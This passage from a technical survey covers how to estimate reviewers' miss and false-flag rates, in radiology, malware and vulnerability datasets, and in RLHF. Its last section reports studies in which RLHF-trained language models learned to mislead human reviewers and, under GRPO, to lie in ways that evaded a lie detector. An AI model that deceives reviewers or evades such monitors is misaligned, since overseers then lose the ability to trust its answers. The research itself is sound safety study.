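| f, estimated by the model | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
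| m, measured against the majority vote | 15% | 25% | 16% |
| f, measured against the majority vote | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.3% |

The miss rates are at least ten times the false-flag rates, again without any deception. One likely reason is that positive cases are rare. The model's estimated base rate is 5.4%, and reader 1's signal detection criterion is about 0.8, close to the 0.95 that would minimise total mistakes at that base rate.

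Measuring the readers against the majority vote makes them look better, partly because each reader's own verdict counts toward the majority. The majority vote also labels an affected man as unaffected whenever two or more readers missed him, which the model estimates happened to 17 or 18 of about 92 affected men.

Not knowing which men were affected makes the estimate of reader 1's miss rate less precise. Its standard error is 11 percentage points, but it would be about 4 if biopsies or better scans had identified the 92 affected men. The estimate from 1,692 X-rays is about as precise as one from 14 men known to be affected.

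### Two readers in two populations

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates with only two readers. Both readers judge cases from two populations with different base rates, and the method assumes that each reader's error rates are the same in both populations. There are six unknowns: four error rates and two base rates. Each population supplies three independent frequencies, which gives six equations.

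Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The calculation takes three steps.

1. Between the school district and the sanatorium, the share of positive results rose by 66.2 points for the Mantoux and 65.8 for the Tine. Each rise equals the test's 1 − m − f times the same difference in base rates, so the ratio of the rises, 0.993, is the ratio of the two tests' 1 − m − f.
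2. In each population, divide the covariance of the two tests by that ratio. If s is the Mantoux's share of positive results, the quotient equals (s − f)(1 − m − s) for the Mantoux.
3. This gives two equations for the Mantoux's f and m: (0.032 − f)(0.968 − m) = 0.024 in the school district and (0.694 − f)(0.306 − m) = 0.187 in the sanatorium.

The solution is f = 0.7% and m = 3.4% for the Mantoux, which gives f = 1.6% and m = 3.1% for the Tine and base rates of 2.7% and 72%. Hui and Walter could check the miss rates against a separate study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, which found 3.0% for the Mantoux and 3.3% for the Tine.

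With base rates this far apart, a cruder method also works. If we treat the Mantoux as perfect, we can estimate the Tine's f as 1.7% from the school district and its m as 3.4% from the sanatorium. Similarly, when a queue contains almost no malware, nearly all of a reviewer's flags are false, so the share of samples flagged is close to f.

A skin test always counts a swelling above a set size as positive, but human reviewers may not keep the same error rates in two queues, since people flag less readily when targets are rare. Hanada and Futami avoid this problem by dividing a single pool into samples with high and low detector scores. The reviewers need not see the scores. The two groups must have different base rates, and the estimates become unstable if the difference is small. The reviewers' error rates must also be the same in both groups, but disguised malware that lowers the detector's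 score may well fool reviewers too.

### The solution with the classes swapped

Each of these calculations also has the twin solution described earlier, with the classes swapped. The readings of the asbestos workers' X-rays fit equally well if 94.6% of the men had thickened linings and reader 1 missed 98.9% of those men and flagged 76.5% of the healthy ones. Swapping the classes changes m + f to 2 − (m + f), so only one of the two solutions meets the usual condition m + f < 1.

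Imposing the condition on one trusted reader is enough, because the swap changes all the readers at once. Hui and Walter suggest imposing it on the established test, which would have no practical value if it failed the condition.

### Readers who miss the same cases

Shared mistakes bias all of these methods, as they did with the antivirus engines. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption does not hold in practice. For instance, nearly every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer, so agreement depends partly on the case.

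Suppose that three readers examine 10,000 scans, of which 1,000 show cancer. The cancer is obvious in 700 of these, and each reader misses 10% of them. It is subtle in the other 300, and each reader misses 80% of those. Each reader has an overall m of 31% and an f of 2%. The readers err independently within each kind of scan. The three-reader method gives the following results.

| | True value | Estimate |
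|---|---|---|
| Miss rate m | 31% | 11% |
| False-flag rate f | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Base rate | 10% | 7.3% |

All three readers miss 154 of the subtle cancers, so the method cannot distinguish them from healthy scans. Another 115 get a single flag, and the method treats most of those flags as false alarms. The estimated miss rate is therefore close to the rate for plain cancers alone. Correcting a detector's threshold with these estimates would lower it from 0.5 to 0.46, while the true average rates would lower it to 0.36.

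The results would not reveal the problem, because a model with seven unknowns can fit the seven frequencies exactly. Walter and Irwig also warn that a reader may look less skilled only because the other readers make the same errors as each other. Similarly, an analyst who alone recognised a new disguise would seem to have a high false-flag rate, and the method would give that analyst's votes less weight.

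Four readers produce more frequencies than the independent model has parameters, so we can check whether the model fits. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, examined how well such checks work. They simulated four diagnostic tests in 504 scenarios, with 1,000 data sets each. Tests 1 and 2 tended to give the same results on diseased patients. The independent model typically overstated the sensitivity of these two tests by 9 percentage points, and by about 40 in the worst scenarios. It also tended to underestimate the base rate.

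The usual checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of the data sets but rarely found the cause. They identified tests 1 and 2 as a dependent pair in only 10% to 12% of cases and wrongly identified tests 3 and 4 in 50% to 65%, so a team that followed these checks would often correct for the wrong pair.

### Models with case difficulty

Another approach is to include the difficulty of each case in the model. Raykar and colleagues sketch one version, and Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, tested a similar one. Each diseased patient has a hidden value s, drawn from a standard bell curve, that says how easy the disease is to detect. The probability that test j catches it is

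1 / (1 + e^−(a_j + c_j × s)),

where a_j sets the test's sensitivity for a typical patient and c_j sets how much the patient matters. With a typical sensitivity of 65% and c_j = 1, the sensitivity for the middle half of patients ranges from 48% to 78%. If c_j = 0 for every test, the model reduces to constant error rates. The tests can now agree either because they are accurate or because a case is easy.

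Healthy patients have a separate hidden value because false positives can also share a cause. Keddie and colleagues give the example of other parasites that set off several tests at once. This closely resembles the way antivirus engines flagged the same obfuscated but harmless programs.

In their simulations of 500 patients and five tests, assuming that the tests were independent gave biased estimates when four of them shared a dependence on the patient. When there was no such dependence, allowing for it reduced precision only slightly. They therefore recommend the more general model even to researchers who are unsure whether they need it.

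*Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes the main alternative to a shared difficulty, which is to add a separate term for each pair of tests suspected of dependence. This requires knowing the right pairs, and the usual checks rarely reveal them. A shared difficulty doesn't require choosing pairs. It also suits disguised malicious samples, because the disguise can affect every reviewer who looks at the sample.

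Similar models exist for human labellers in general. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) models each item by its difficulty, by how sharply it separates good raters from bad ones, and by the chance that a rater guesses it correctly. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the labeller, and passing influences such as tiredness. Asking the same analyst to label a sample twice exposes slips, and asking a second analyst exposes personal tendencies. Neither helps much when a sample is difficult because its disguise works on everyone.

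Modeling difficulty also adds unknowns, and the existing unknowns already use up all the frequencies that three readers provide. Estimating difficulty therefore takes at least a fourth reader or further assumptions. The labels also don't reveal the 154 subtle cancers that nobody flagged, so a model has to infer their number from the cases that some readers caught, assuming that difficulty follows a bell curve. The inferred number could be far off if most malware is easy to spot and one campaign is almost impossible, because difficulty then doesn't follow a bell curve.

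### Calibration measured with several reviewers

Developers may also want to know whether a detector's scores can be read as probabilities. A detector is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the samples it scores 0.8 are malicious. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between the score and the true share of malicious samples at that score.

Hanada and Futami (October 2026) studied what happens when only reviewers' verdicts are available. If the reviewer in the running example (m = 0.20, f = 0.05) labels samples that a perfectly calibrated detector scored 0.8, only 65% get a malicious label. The detector then seems overconfident, and labelling more samples makes the 65% estimate more precise but no closer to the true 80%.

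Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. Averaging the verdicts of any number of reviewers with the same rates still gives 65%, while a majority vote of three independent reviewers gives 72%. Hanada and Futami prove that any fixed rule of this kind gives the right share at every score only if the rule's own m and f are both zero. A majority vote of many independent reviewers with m below one half would come close, but adding reviewers does not remove the error if they all tend to miss the same disguised samples.

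Their correction applies the formula that recovers η from a score to each verdict, giving (verdict − f) / (1 − m − f), where a malicious verdict is 1 and a benign one is 0. In the running example, a malicious verdict becomes 1.27 and a benign one becomes −0.07, and the corrected values average 0.8 over the samples scored 0.8. The error rates can be estimated from three or more reviewers, or from two reviewers and two score groups.

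The correction matters most when developers adjust the scores to fit the labels. Hanada and Futami trained detectors on four public data sets and simulated two to four unreliable labellers. They then divided the scores into intervals and replaced each score with the average label in its interval. The table shows the calibration error against the original labels.

| Data set | Before adjustment | Adjusted to averaged verdicts | Adjusted to corrected verdicts |
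|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| CreditDefault | 8.4% | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| HMDA | 6.4% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| MEPS | 10.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |

Adjusting to the averaged verdicts made calibration worse on three of the four data sets. The correction helped on all four with this adjustment method, but it made calibration slightly worse on MEPS with another method that rescales all scores by a single parameter.

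Another test used photographs of animals and vehicles that real people had labelled. Adjusting to the averaged labels cut the apparent calibration error from 2.8% to 0.5%, but the error against the reference labels grew. A developer with only the human labels would have seen a clear improvement. The corrected adjustment raised the apparent error to 4.3% but reduced the error against the reference labels.

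The correction assumes that, within each true class, a reviewer's error rates do not change with the detector's score. Malware whose disguise fools both the detector and the reviewers breaks this assumption, because reviewers then miss more of the low-scoring malware. For example, suppose the detector gives a group of samples a score of 0.1, and 10% of them are in fact malicious. If reviewers miss 60% of those malicious samples and f is still 0.05, they flag 8.5% of the group. Correcting with the overall m of 0.20 turns this into an estimated risk of 4.7%, so the detector seems to overstate the risk even though its score is accurate.

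## Software flaws that nobody has found yet

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that attackers can exploit. Datasets for training vulnerability detectors usually consist of functions, the named blocks of code that make up a program, labeled using past fixes. When developers fix a vulnerability, they save the changes together as a *commit*. Researchers label the old version of every function the commit changed "vulnerable" and label other functions, often those in the same files, "safe".

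The reviewer here is the whole process of finding, reporting and fixing flaws. Its miss rate m is the share of vulnerable functions whose flaws nobody had reported when the researchers collected the data. If a fix proves that a function was vulnerable, then f = 0 and the noise is one-sided. *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2021) points out that researchers have no separate source for the safe label and give it to any code without a reported flaw. Undetected malware gets into benign sets in the same way, but programmers usually create flaws by accident and so have no reason to disguise them.

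### Hidden flaws in Firefox

In *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects*, Croft, Babar and Chen (2022) measured how many flaws such labels miss in 22 releases of the Firefox web browser. They labelled whole source files instead of functions. They collected the flaws that Firefox's developers had publicly reported for each release, then looked for two kinds of hidden flaw. *Latent* flaws were already in the code, but the developers reported them only for a later release. *Silent* flaws were ones the developers fixed without listing them in a public security notice.

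An average release had about 9,600 files, with 20 reported flaws, 22 silent ones and 61 latent ones. Across all releases, 443 of the 2,258 flaws had been reported, so m was at least 0.80. Some flaws probably remained undiscovered when the study ended, which would make the true figure higher. The researchers also could not trace a flaw back to earlier releases if the fix only added lines, such as a missing check.

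### Learning from found flaws and unlabelled code

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, treat examples without a positive label as unlabelled instead of negative. With f = 0, the general formula for noisy labels becomes

score = (1 − m)η,

where η is again the true probability that a function is vulnerable. Dividing the score by 1 − m recovers η. If people have found 60% of the flaws, 1 − m is 0.6 and a score of 0.30 means η = 0.5.

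To estimate 1 − m, developers set aside some of the data, train the detector on the rest, and average its scores over the held-out functions labelled vulnerable. These functions are all vulnerable, and if the detector's features make that clear, η is 1 and the score is exactly 1 − m. Elkan and Noto prefer this average to the highest score as an estimate, because the highest score depends on a single example.

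Their second method uses the first detector's scores to weight the examples and then trains again. Of 100 functions that score 0.30, 50 are vulnerable, and people have found the flaws in 30 of them. The other 20 vulnerable functions are among the 70 unlabelled ones. Each unlabelled function therefore counts as 0.29 of a vulnerable example (20 / 70) and 0.71 of a safe one. In general, the vulnerable share is

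[m / (1 − m)] × [score / (1 − score)].

Elkan and Noto tested both methods on protein records. A specialised database supplied 2,453 positive examples, and 348 of the 4,906 unlabelled records also belonged in it. The true value of 1 − m was 0.876, and every estimate was within 0.15% of that. The F1 score was 0.931 with divided scores, 0.942 with weighted examples and 0.947 with the true labels. This was an easy case because only 12% of the positive records lacked labels, compared with at least 80% of the flaws in Firefox.

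### When the found flaws are not typical

The method assumes that every flaw has the same chance of being found. The estimate of 1 − m also requires the classes to be separable, meaning that a function's features determine its class. Elkan and Noto state the first assumption explicitly, while the second comes from a step in the proof that sets η to 1 for every labelled positive.

If the classes overlap, the estimate of 1 − m is too low. Suppose 1 − m is 0.6 and the found flaws have an average η of 0.7. Their average score is then 0.42. Dividing a score of 0.30 by 0.42 gives a probability of 0.71 instead of the correct 0.5.

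The Firefox data contradict the first assumption. Among the latent flaws, buffer overflows (writing or reading past the end of a block of memory) stayed hidden for 209 days on average. "Use after free" errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released, stayed hidden for 246 days, and failures to check input properly for only 26. Latent flaws were also unusually common in the folders for media and for communication between processes.

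Such differences bias the estimate in the other direction. Suppose that half of all flaws are input errors, of which people have found 90%, and half are memory errors, of which they have found 30%. People have then found 60% of all flaws, so 1 − m is 0.6. But input errors make up three quarters of the found flaws, so the average score of the held-out ones is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. A function that certainly contains a memory error scores 0.30, and the correction raises this to a probability of only 0.40. The method therefore underestimates m and still lets through the kind of flaw that people tend to miss.

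Croft and colleagues tested the correction on Firefox by training on one release and predicting flaws two releases later.

| Training method | AUC | Flaws detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on reported flaws | 0.704 | 58% |
| Elkan and Noto's division by 1 − m | 0.733 | 61% |
| Two-stage relabelling | 0.773 | 67% |
| Ordinary training with known hidden flaws labelled | 0.886 | 73% |

Dividing every score by the same number does not change their order, so it cannot have caused the small rise in AUC in the second row, which was not statistically significant. Two-stage relabelling first treats the unlabelled files that least resemble the vulnerable ones as safe. A classifier trained on those files and the reported flaws then labels the rest. This gave a significant improvement, although only 3% of the files it marked as suspicious contained a known hidden flaw.

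The last row shows how much complete labels might help, but it probably overstates the benefit. A latent flaw can be in the same file in both the training and test releases, so a detector trained on its label may simply recognise the file.

More recent methods try to drop the random-sample assumption. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing approaches either need to know each positive example's chance of being labeled or make overly restrictive assumptions about how labels arise. For software flaws, that chance would be the probability that somebody finds a particular flaw, which nobody can measure directly.

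### Harmless functions labelled vulnerable

The assumption that f = 0 also fails, because a security fix often changes functions that had no flaw. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) checked 70 randomly chosen "vulnerable" labels in each of several datasets. In BigVul, a widely used collection of C and C++ functions, 54% of the labels they checked were correct. About half of the wrong labels came from commits that BigVul's builders had mistaken for security fixes. The rest came from cleanup that accompanied a fix, or from unrelated changes in the same commit.

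Other audits gave different figures for the same datasets. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, checked 50 functions from each of several datasets and took some figures from an earlier audit. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, cite a third audit, by Risse and colleagues, of 100 functions per dataset. The table shows the share of "vulnerable" labels that each audit found correct.

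| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | 47% | 24% |
| BigVul | 54% | 39% | 25% |
| DiverseVul | not checked | 65% | 60% |

Samples this small can easily be off by ten points, but that does not explain the range for Devign. The error rate also depends on what the auditors counted as a vulnerable function. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed code was relevant to the reported flaw, and counted doubtful cases as correct. Ding and colleagues asked whether the function itself contained a vulnerability, and did not count flaws that arise only from several functions together.

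Even the mildest of these figures for BigVul is a problem for one-sided methods. The version that Croft and colleagues examined has 188,636 functions, 5.8% of which are labeled vulnerable. If 46% of those labels are wrong, about 5,000 safe functions are mislabeled. That is only 2.7% of safe functions, so f is close to 0, as the one-sided model assumes. But safe functions are so common that even this small f makes nearly half of the vulnerable labels wrong.

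Elkan and Noto's estimate of 1 − m is then too low. Suppose that the true value is 0.6 and the classes are separable. The real flaws in the held-out set score 0.6, but the harmless functions labelled vulnerable score about 0.03, which lowers the average to 0.34. A score of 0.30 then becomes a probability of 0.89, when the correct figure is 0.48.

### Detectors trained on these labels

Croft and colleagues used the functions they had checked to test LineVul, then among the best detectors. All of these functions were originally labeled vulnerable, so every flag was correct by those labels. By the corrected labels, half of the functions it flagged on BigVul were harmless. Harmless functions made up 46% of the sample, so LineVul flagged them about as readily as the truly vulnerable ones. It seems to have learned what kind of code developers change during a security fix.

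Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with two stricter rules. They labelled a function vulnerable if it was the only one a security fix changed, or if the vulnerability's official description pointed to it. In checks of 50 functions, 86% of the labels were correct under the first rule and 92% under the second. But these rules leave out many flaws whose fixes changed several functions, so the labelled flaws are even less typical of all flaws than before.

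After training on BigVul, StarCoder2, a language model for code, had an F1 score of 68% on BigVul's test functions and 3% on PrimeVul's. Training on PrimeVul raised its PrimeVul score only to 18%. Wrong labels explain only part of the gap between the two test sets. About 13% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set also appeared in its training set, and vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers F1 for any detector that raises false alarms.

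PrimeVul also pairs vulnerable functions with their fixed versions, which share at least 80% of their text. StarCoder2 classified both versions as safe in 88% of pairs and got both right in 2%. Vulnerable and safe functions overlapped heavily for this detector, so Elkan and Noto's separability assumption would have failed badly. StarCoder2 dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

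### Checking labels by running the code

Researchers still use PrimeVul. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026), for example, compares several detectors on it. Other dataset builders have tried to automate the audit. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes CleanVul, for which a language model scored each code change from 0 to 4 by how likely it was to be the actual repair.

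Zhang and Chen went further in October 2026 by running the code. They used an AI agent based on Claude Opus 5.0 to audit all 35,849 vulnerable labels in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. For each label, the agent tried to rebuild the old program, construct an input that triggered the flaw, and run the same input on the repaired version. The agent could reject a label only if the attack failed and it could show that the disputed lines had run and explain from the source code why they were harmless.

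| Outcome | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw confirmed | 20,510 | 57% |
| Label rejected | 6,819 | 19% |
| Attacked but undecided | 7,981 | 22% |
| No usable test | 539 | 2% |

One fix to Zstandard, a data compression library, shows how labelling errors arise. The commit changed four functions, and BigVul's builders labelled all four vulnerable. The agent made one of them write past the end of a buffer. The commit had only added debugging messages to the other three.

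The two researchers reviewed 581 decisions without seeing the agent's verdicts. They agreed with at least 90% of the confirmations and 93% of the rejections in every dataset. The agent's verdicts also matched those of the audit by Risse and colleagues on 77% of the BigVul functions that both had decided. That audit matched the one by Croft and colleagues at the same rate. On this evidence, the agent's verdicts are about as reliable as those of human auditors.

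When Zhang and Chen tested five existing detectors on the corrected labels, every detector's F1 fell on both BigVul and DiverseVul, by 0.04 to 0.27. Retraining on corrected labels raised F1 for four of the five on each dataset. The corrected datasets leave out the undecided functions, many of which probably have flaws that are hard to trigger. Like malware datasets that drop files with few detections, they may therefore be easier to classify than real code.

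### Checks on the safe class

Almost every audit covers only the vulnerable labels, because it is hard to show that code has no flaws. Functions that appear more than once allow a partial check of the safe labels. Zhang and Chen found that 10% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable in the three datasets also appear with a safe label, usually in another dataset. Unless the surrounding code makes one copy vulnerable and the other safe, one of the two labels must be wrong.

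Fixed versions of vulnerable functions may also still contain flaws. *R+R* (2025) found incomplete repairs in a dataset for training automatic repair tools. *Security Is Relative* (2026) examined 97 apparent false alarms by a detector and found that 17 were genuine security concerns. In one, from the QEMU emulator, the "fixed" code still contained a developer's note about the missing check that the detector had flagged.

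*ARVO* (2026) found both kinds of error in the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs generated inputs until they crash. In 1,519 cases, the archived original program did not crash on the recorded input, so the researchers counted the reports as false. In more than 300 others, the newest version of a supposedly repaired program was still vulnerable. One such flaw remained open for about two years while marked as fixed.

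*SkillSecurer* (2026) audited 130 "skills", add-ons that give AI agents new abilities, that had previously been classed as likely benign. A scanner reported 87 problems in 45 of them, and a majority of human reviewers confirmed 74 of those problems. Even if each of the 13 rejected findings was the only one for its skill, at least 32 skills (about 25%) had a confirmed weakness. The original label was not necessarily wrong, because it meant only that a skill contained no deliberate attack. But a developer who reused it to mean "secure" would mislabel at least those 32 skills.

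AI tools that search for flaws could also be used to label code as safe, but a tool can report no flaws even when the code has them. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) lists three explanations for a lack of reported flaws: the code is clean, the model examined a flaw and judged the code safe, or the flaw never reached the model or the final report. Before any analysis began, one tool, OpenAnt, dropped files whose names had no extension, so it missed every flaw in them, however capable the model was.

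### Discarding different shares of each class

If one class has most of the wrong labels, developers can discard suspicious examples mainly from that class. Elkind does this in *Where we’re going, we don’t need (negative) labels* for malware and web addresses generated by malware. The method estimates what share of the unlabelled examples are malicious, removes that share, starting with those the detector scores as most suspicious, and retrains the detector. It keeps every example labelled malicious. Elkind reports that this produces better detectors than treating all unlabelled examples as benign. However, in two of the three experiments, the hidden malicious examples were a random sample, unlike the malware that reviewers would miss in practice.

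*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate discard rate for each class. The task comes from astronomy, where software compares new telescope images with older ones to find objects that have changed, such as exploding stars, but most detections are artefacts of the comparison. The researchers added artificial stars to the images and labelled them "real". They labelled everything else "bogus", although it included some genuine events, so nearly all the label noise was in the bogus class.

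They adapted *co-teaching*, which discards examples that fit poorly, as Co-teaching+ did in the malware tests. Two neural networks train together, and each learns only from the examples in a batch that the other has kept. Standard co-teaching ranks the whole batch together, so it may discard unusual real events. The asymmetric version ranks each class separately. It discarded only 1% of the examples labelled real and between 5% and 35% of those labelled bogus, depending on the estimated noise.

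To test this, the researchers added artificial stars to the bogus class until they made up 15%, 25% or 35% of the class. The table shows accuracy on 4,820 hand-labelled detections.

| Stars hidden in the bogus class | Ordinary training | Standard co-teaching | Asymmetric co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 91.2% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 15% | 86.6% | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| 25% | 84.9% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
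| 35% | 81.2% | 83.1% | 87.1% |

Separate rates clearly beat standard co-teaching only at 35%. At 15% they did worse, missing 16% of the detections of likely supernovae, against 8% for the standard method. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the 4,820 detections came from only 306 objects. The test was also favourable, because the researchers chose the hidden stars at random and set the discard rates to match the contamination they had created.

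The case for separate discard rates is stronger when one class is rare. Suppose a dataset has 300 functions labelled vulnerable and 9,700 labelled safe. Discarding the worst-fitting 5% overall would remove 500 functions, possibly including all 300 labelled vulnerable, because a detector learns the larger class first. This is why Croft and colleagues rejected this kind of selection for Firefox. Discarding 1% of the functions labelled vulnerable and 5% of those labelled safe would remove only three and 485, respectively.

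This protection depends on the rare class being correctly labelled. If 46% of the vulnerable labels are wrong, as Croft and colleagues found in BigVul, 138 of the 300 functions are harmless, and removing 1% of the 300 leaves at least 135 of those harmless functions in place. Raising the rate to 46% removes 138 functions, but these will be the ones the detector fits worst, whether or not their labels are wrong. If 20 of the 162 real flaws are of an unusual type, they could be among the first removed, and the detector would then have no examples of that type to learn from.

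Discarding the most suspicious functions labelled safe removes hidden flaws, as developers want, but it also removes correctly repaired functions that look almost the same as the vulnerable originals. These repaired functions are the detector's best evidence of what separates a flaw from its repair. Elkind describes a possible feedback loop in which discarding too many safe examples raises the estimated share of hidden positives, which leads the method to discard still more in the next round.

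## Language-model output judged by people and by other models

Developers of language models also train on reviewers' verdicts. Here the samples are answers written by a model, and "wrong" or "dishonest" takes the place of "malicious". The miss rate m is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer accepts, and the false-flag rate f is the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects. (Many papers on this subject treat "correct" as the positive class, so their false positives are misses here.)

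In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate some of a language model's answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict the ratings. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model is a detector in the sense used so far, since developers train it on reviewers' labels, but its scores also change the samples, which here are the language model's answers.

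A rough calculation shows how this can raise m. Suppose 80% of a model's wrong answers are plainly wrong and 20% are convincing, and reviewers accept 20% of the plain ones and 70% of the convincing ones. The overall miss rate m is 0.30. If each round of training reweights the two kinds in proportion to how often reviewers accept them, convincing answers grow from 20% of the wrong answers to 47% after one round and 75% after two. The miss rate rises to 0.43 and then to 0.58, although the reviewers judge each kind as before.

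Training rewards right answers too. If reviewers accept 90% of them, right answers become more common and both kinds of wrong answer become rarer, but the wrong answers that remain are harder to spot. The harm from the higher m therefore depends on whether the model can learn to answer correctly.

### Wrong answers that people accepted

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured m before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a competition-style problem.

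For the question task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on inputs they chose. All earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an answer or program came from the model before or after training.

The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. They trained one on human verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

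| Task and training signal | m before | m after | All verdicts wrong, before | All verdicts wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41% | 65% | 43% | 59% |
| Questions, general reward model | 47% | 70% | 41% | 48% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 30% | 48% | 31% | 46% |

The share of answers that people accepted rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were correct hardly changed. The values of m come from problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Each row has about 100 of these, which gives each rise in m a margin of error of roughly 13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them.

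About half of the answers were right, and with an even split m + f is twice the overall error rate. Under the general reward model, m + f therefore rose from about 0.82 to 0.96, so the verdicts carried almost no information. If accuracy was similar under the task-specific reward model, m + f rose there from about 0.86 to 1.17, and reversing every verdict would have made the verdicts more accurate.

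The reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but after training, they could pass every test the reviewer wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of imitated human verdicts. Accuracy improved and m rose much less, which supports their explanation that errors in the training signal had raised m.

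### Doubts about the training

Later papers have cited this result more often than they have tested it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper about sudden changes in trained behaviour, cites it as real-world support. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a new experiment in which RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and also increased four kinds of misleading language, such as unverified claims. This finding is consistent with the earlier result, but the experiment did not measure m.

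Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran part of the question task in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems in the original code. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and it did not give the reward model the passage at all. A model trained under these conditions cannot learn to answer correctly, so training can only make its answers sound more correct.

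They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they restored the original limits on access to the passage but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the passage.

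Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They found milder truncation in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and said they would be somewhat surprised if such issues explained most of the programming result. In the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers reply that many companies also truncate their training data, and that hiding the passage imitates human reviewers who have no time to check a long text.

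The critique is convincing about the cause. In the original question-answering experiments, neither the model nor the reward model could tell which answer was right, so the results are a poor guide to well-run training. The critique does not undermine the measurement, because human readers who had the passage in front of them did accept far more of the trained model's wrong answers.

The rerun also doesn't show whether m, the share of wrong answers that reviewers accept, stayed constant, because nobody measured it. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72% and m rises from 0.47 to 0.70. Wrong answers that reviewers accept then fall from 24% of all answers to 20%. Users would be better off overall, but the reviewers' verdicts would be a worse guide to which answers were wrong.

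### Lie detectors in the labelling step

If reviewers miss dishonest answers, developers can give them a tool that flags some of those answers. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when the tool also misses some. They built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same question, and used 5% of them to train a lie detector that uses a language model's internal activity instead of its words.

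The lie detector then helped label the rest. The simulated reviewers preferred a lie to the truth 73% of the time when the detector had missed the lie, and seldom when the detector had caught it. Cundy and Gleave trained models with up to eight billion parameters on these preferences and measured how often the trained models lied.

The outcome depended heavily on the training algorithm. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) has the model write new answers throughout training and reinforces those that a reward model scores highly.

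| Lie detector's true positive rate | Its miss rate | Training algorithm | Replies that were lies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | GRPO | 8% |
| 57% | 43% | GRPO | 93% |
| 82% | 18% | DPO | 15% |

With GRPO, lying jumped to more than 85% of replies once the true positive rate fell below about 75%. With DPO, lying increased gradually as that rate fell, and stayed under 25% of replies at realistic true positive rates.

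The jump depends on the highest miss rate the model can find for any kind of answer, not on the average miss rate, because GRPO lets a model try many answers and reinforces the ones that score highest. That highest rate can be close to 1 when the average is 0.43. Even with a true positive rate of 57%, the simulated reviewers preferred the lie in fewer than 40% of pairs, because the lie detector had caught most of the lies. A model that simply reflected this average preference would have lied in a minority of replies, which is roughly what DPO produced.

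A third setting that mattered was the penalty GRPO normally includes for moving away from the starting model, which was fairly honest in this experiment. When the true positive rate was around 70%, a strong penalty reduced lying towards zero, while a weak one allowed about 90% undetected lies. The strength of the penalty made much less difference when the true positive rate was around 90%.

Developers choose the lie detector's threshold, which sets the balance between missed lies and false flags. The detector caught about 68% of lies when the threshold allowed it to flag 0.1% of honest replies, and about 91% when it allowed 1%. A team that picks the first threshold to save reviewing time avoids nine false flags per thousand honest replies, but training with GRPO could then produce a model that mostly lies.

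These thresholds come from one data set, simulated reviewers and small models, so 75% or 90% may not be a safe limit for other teams. Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend with model size. They expect lie detectors to be more accurate with larger models, but they also expect the reward model to learn more quickly from the few lies that get through.

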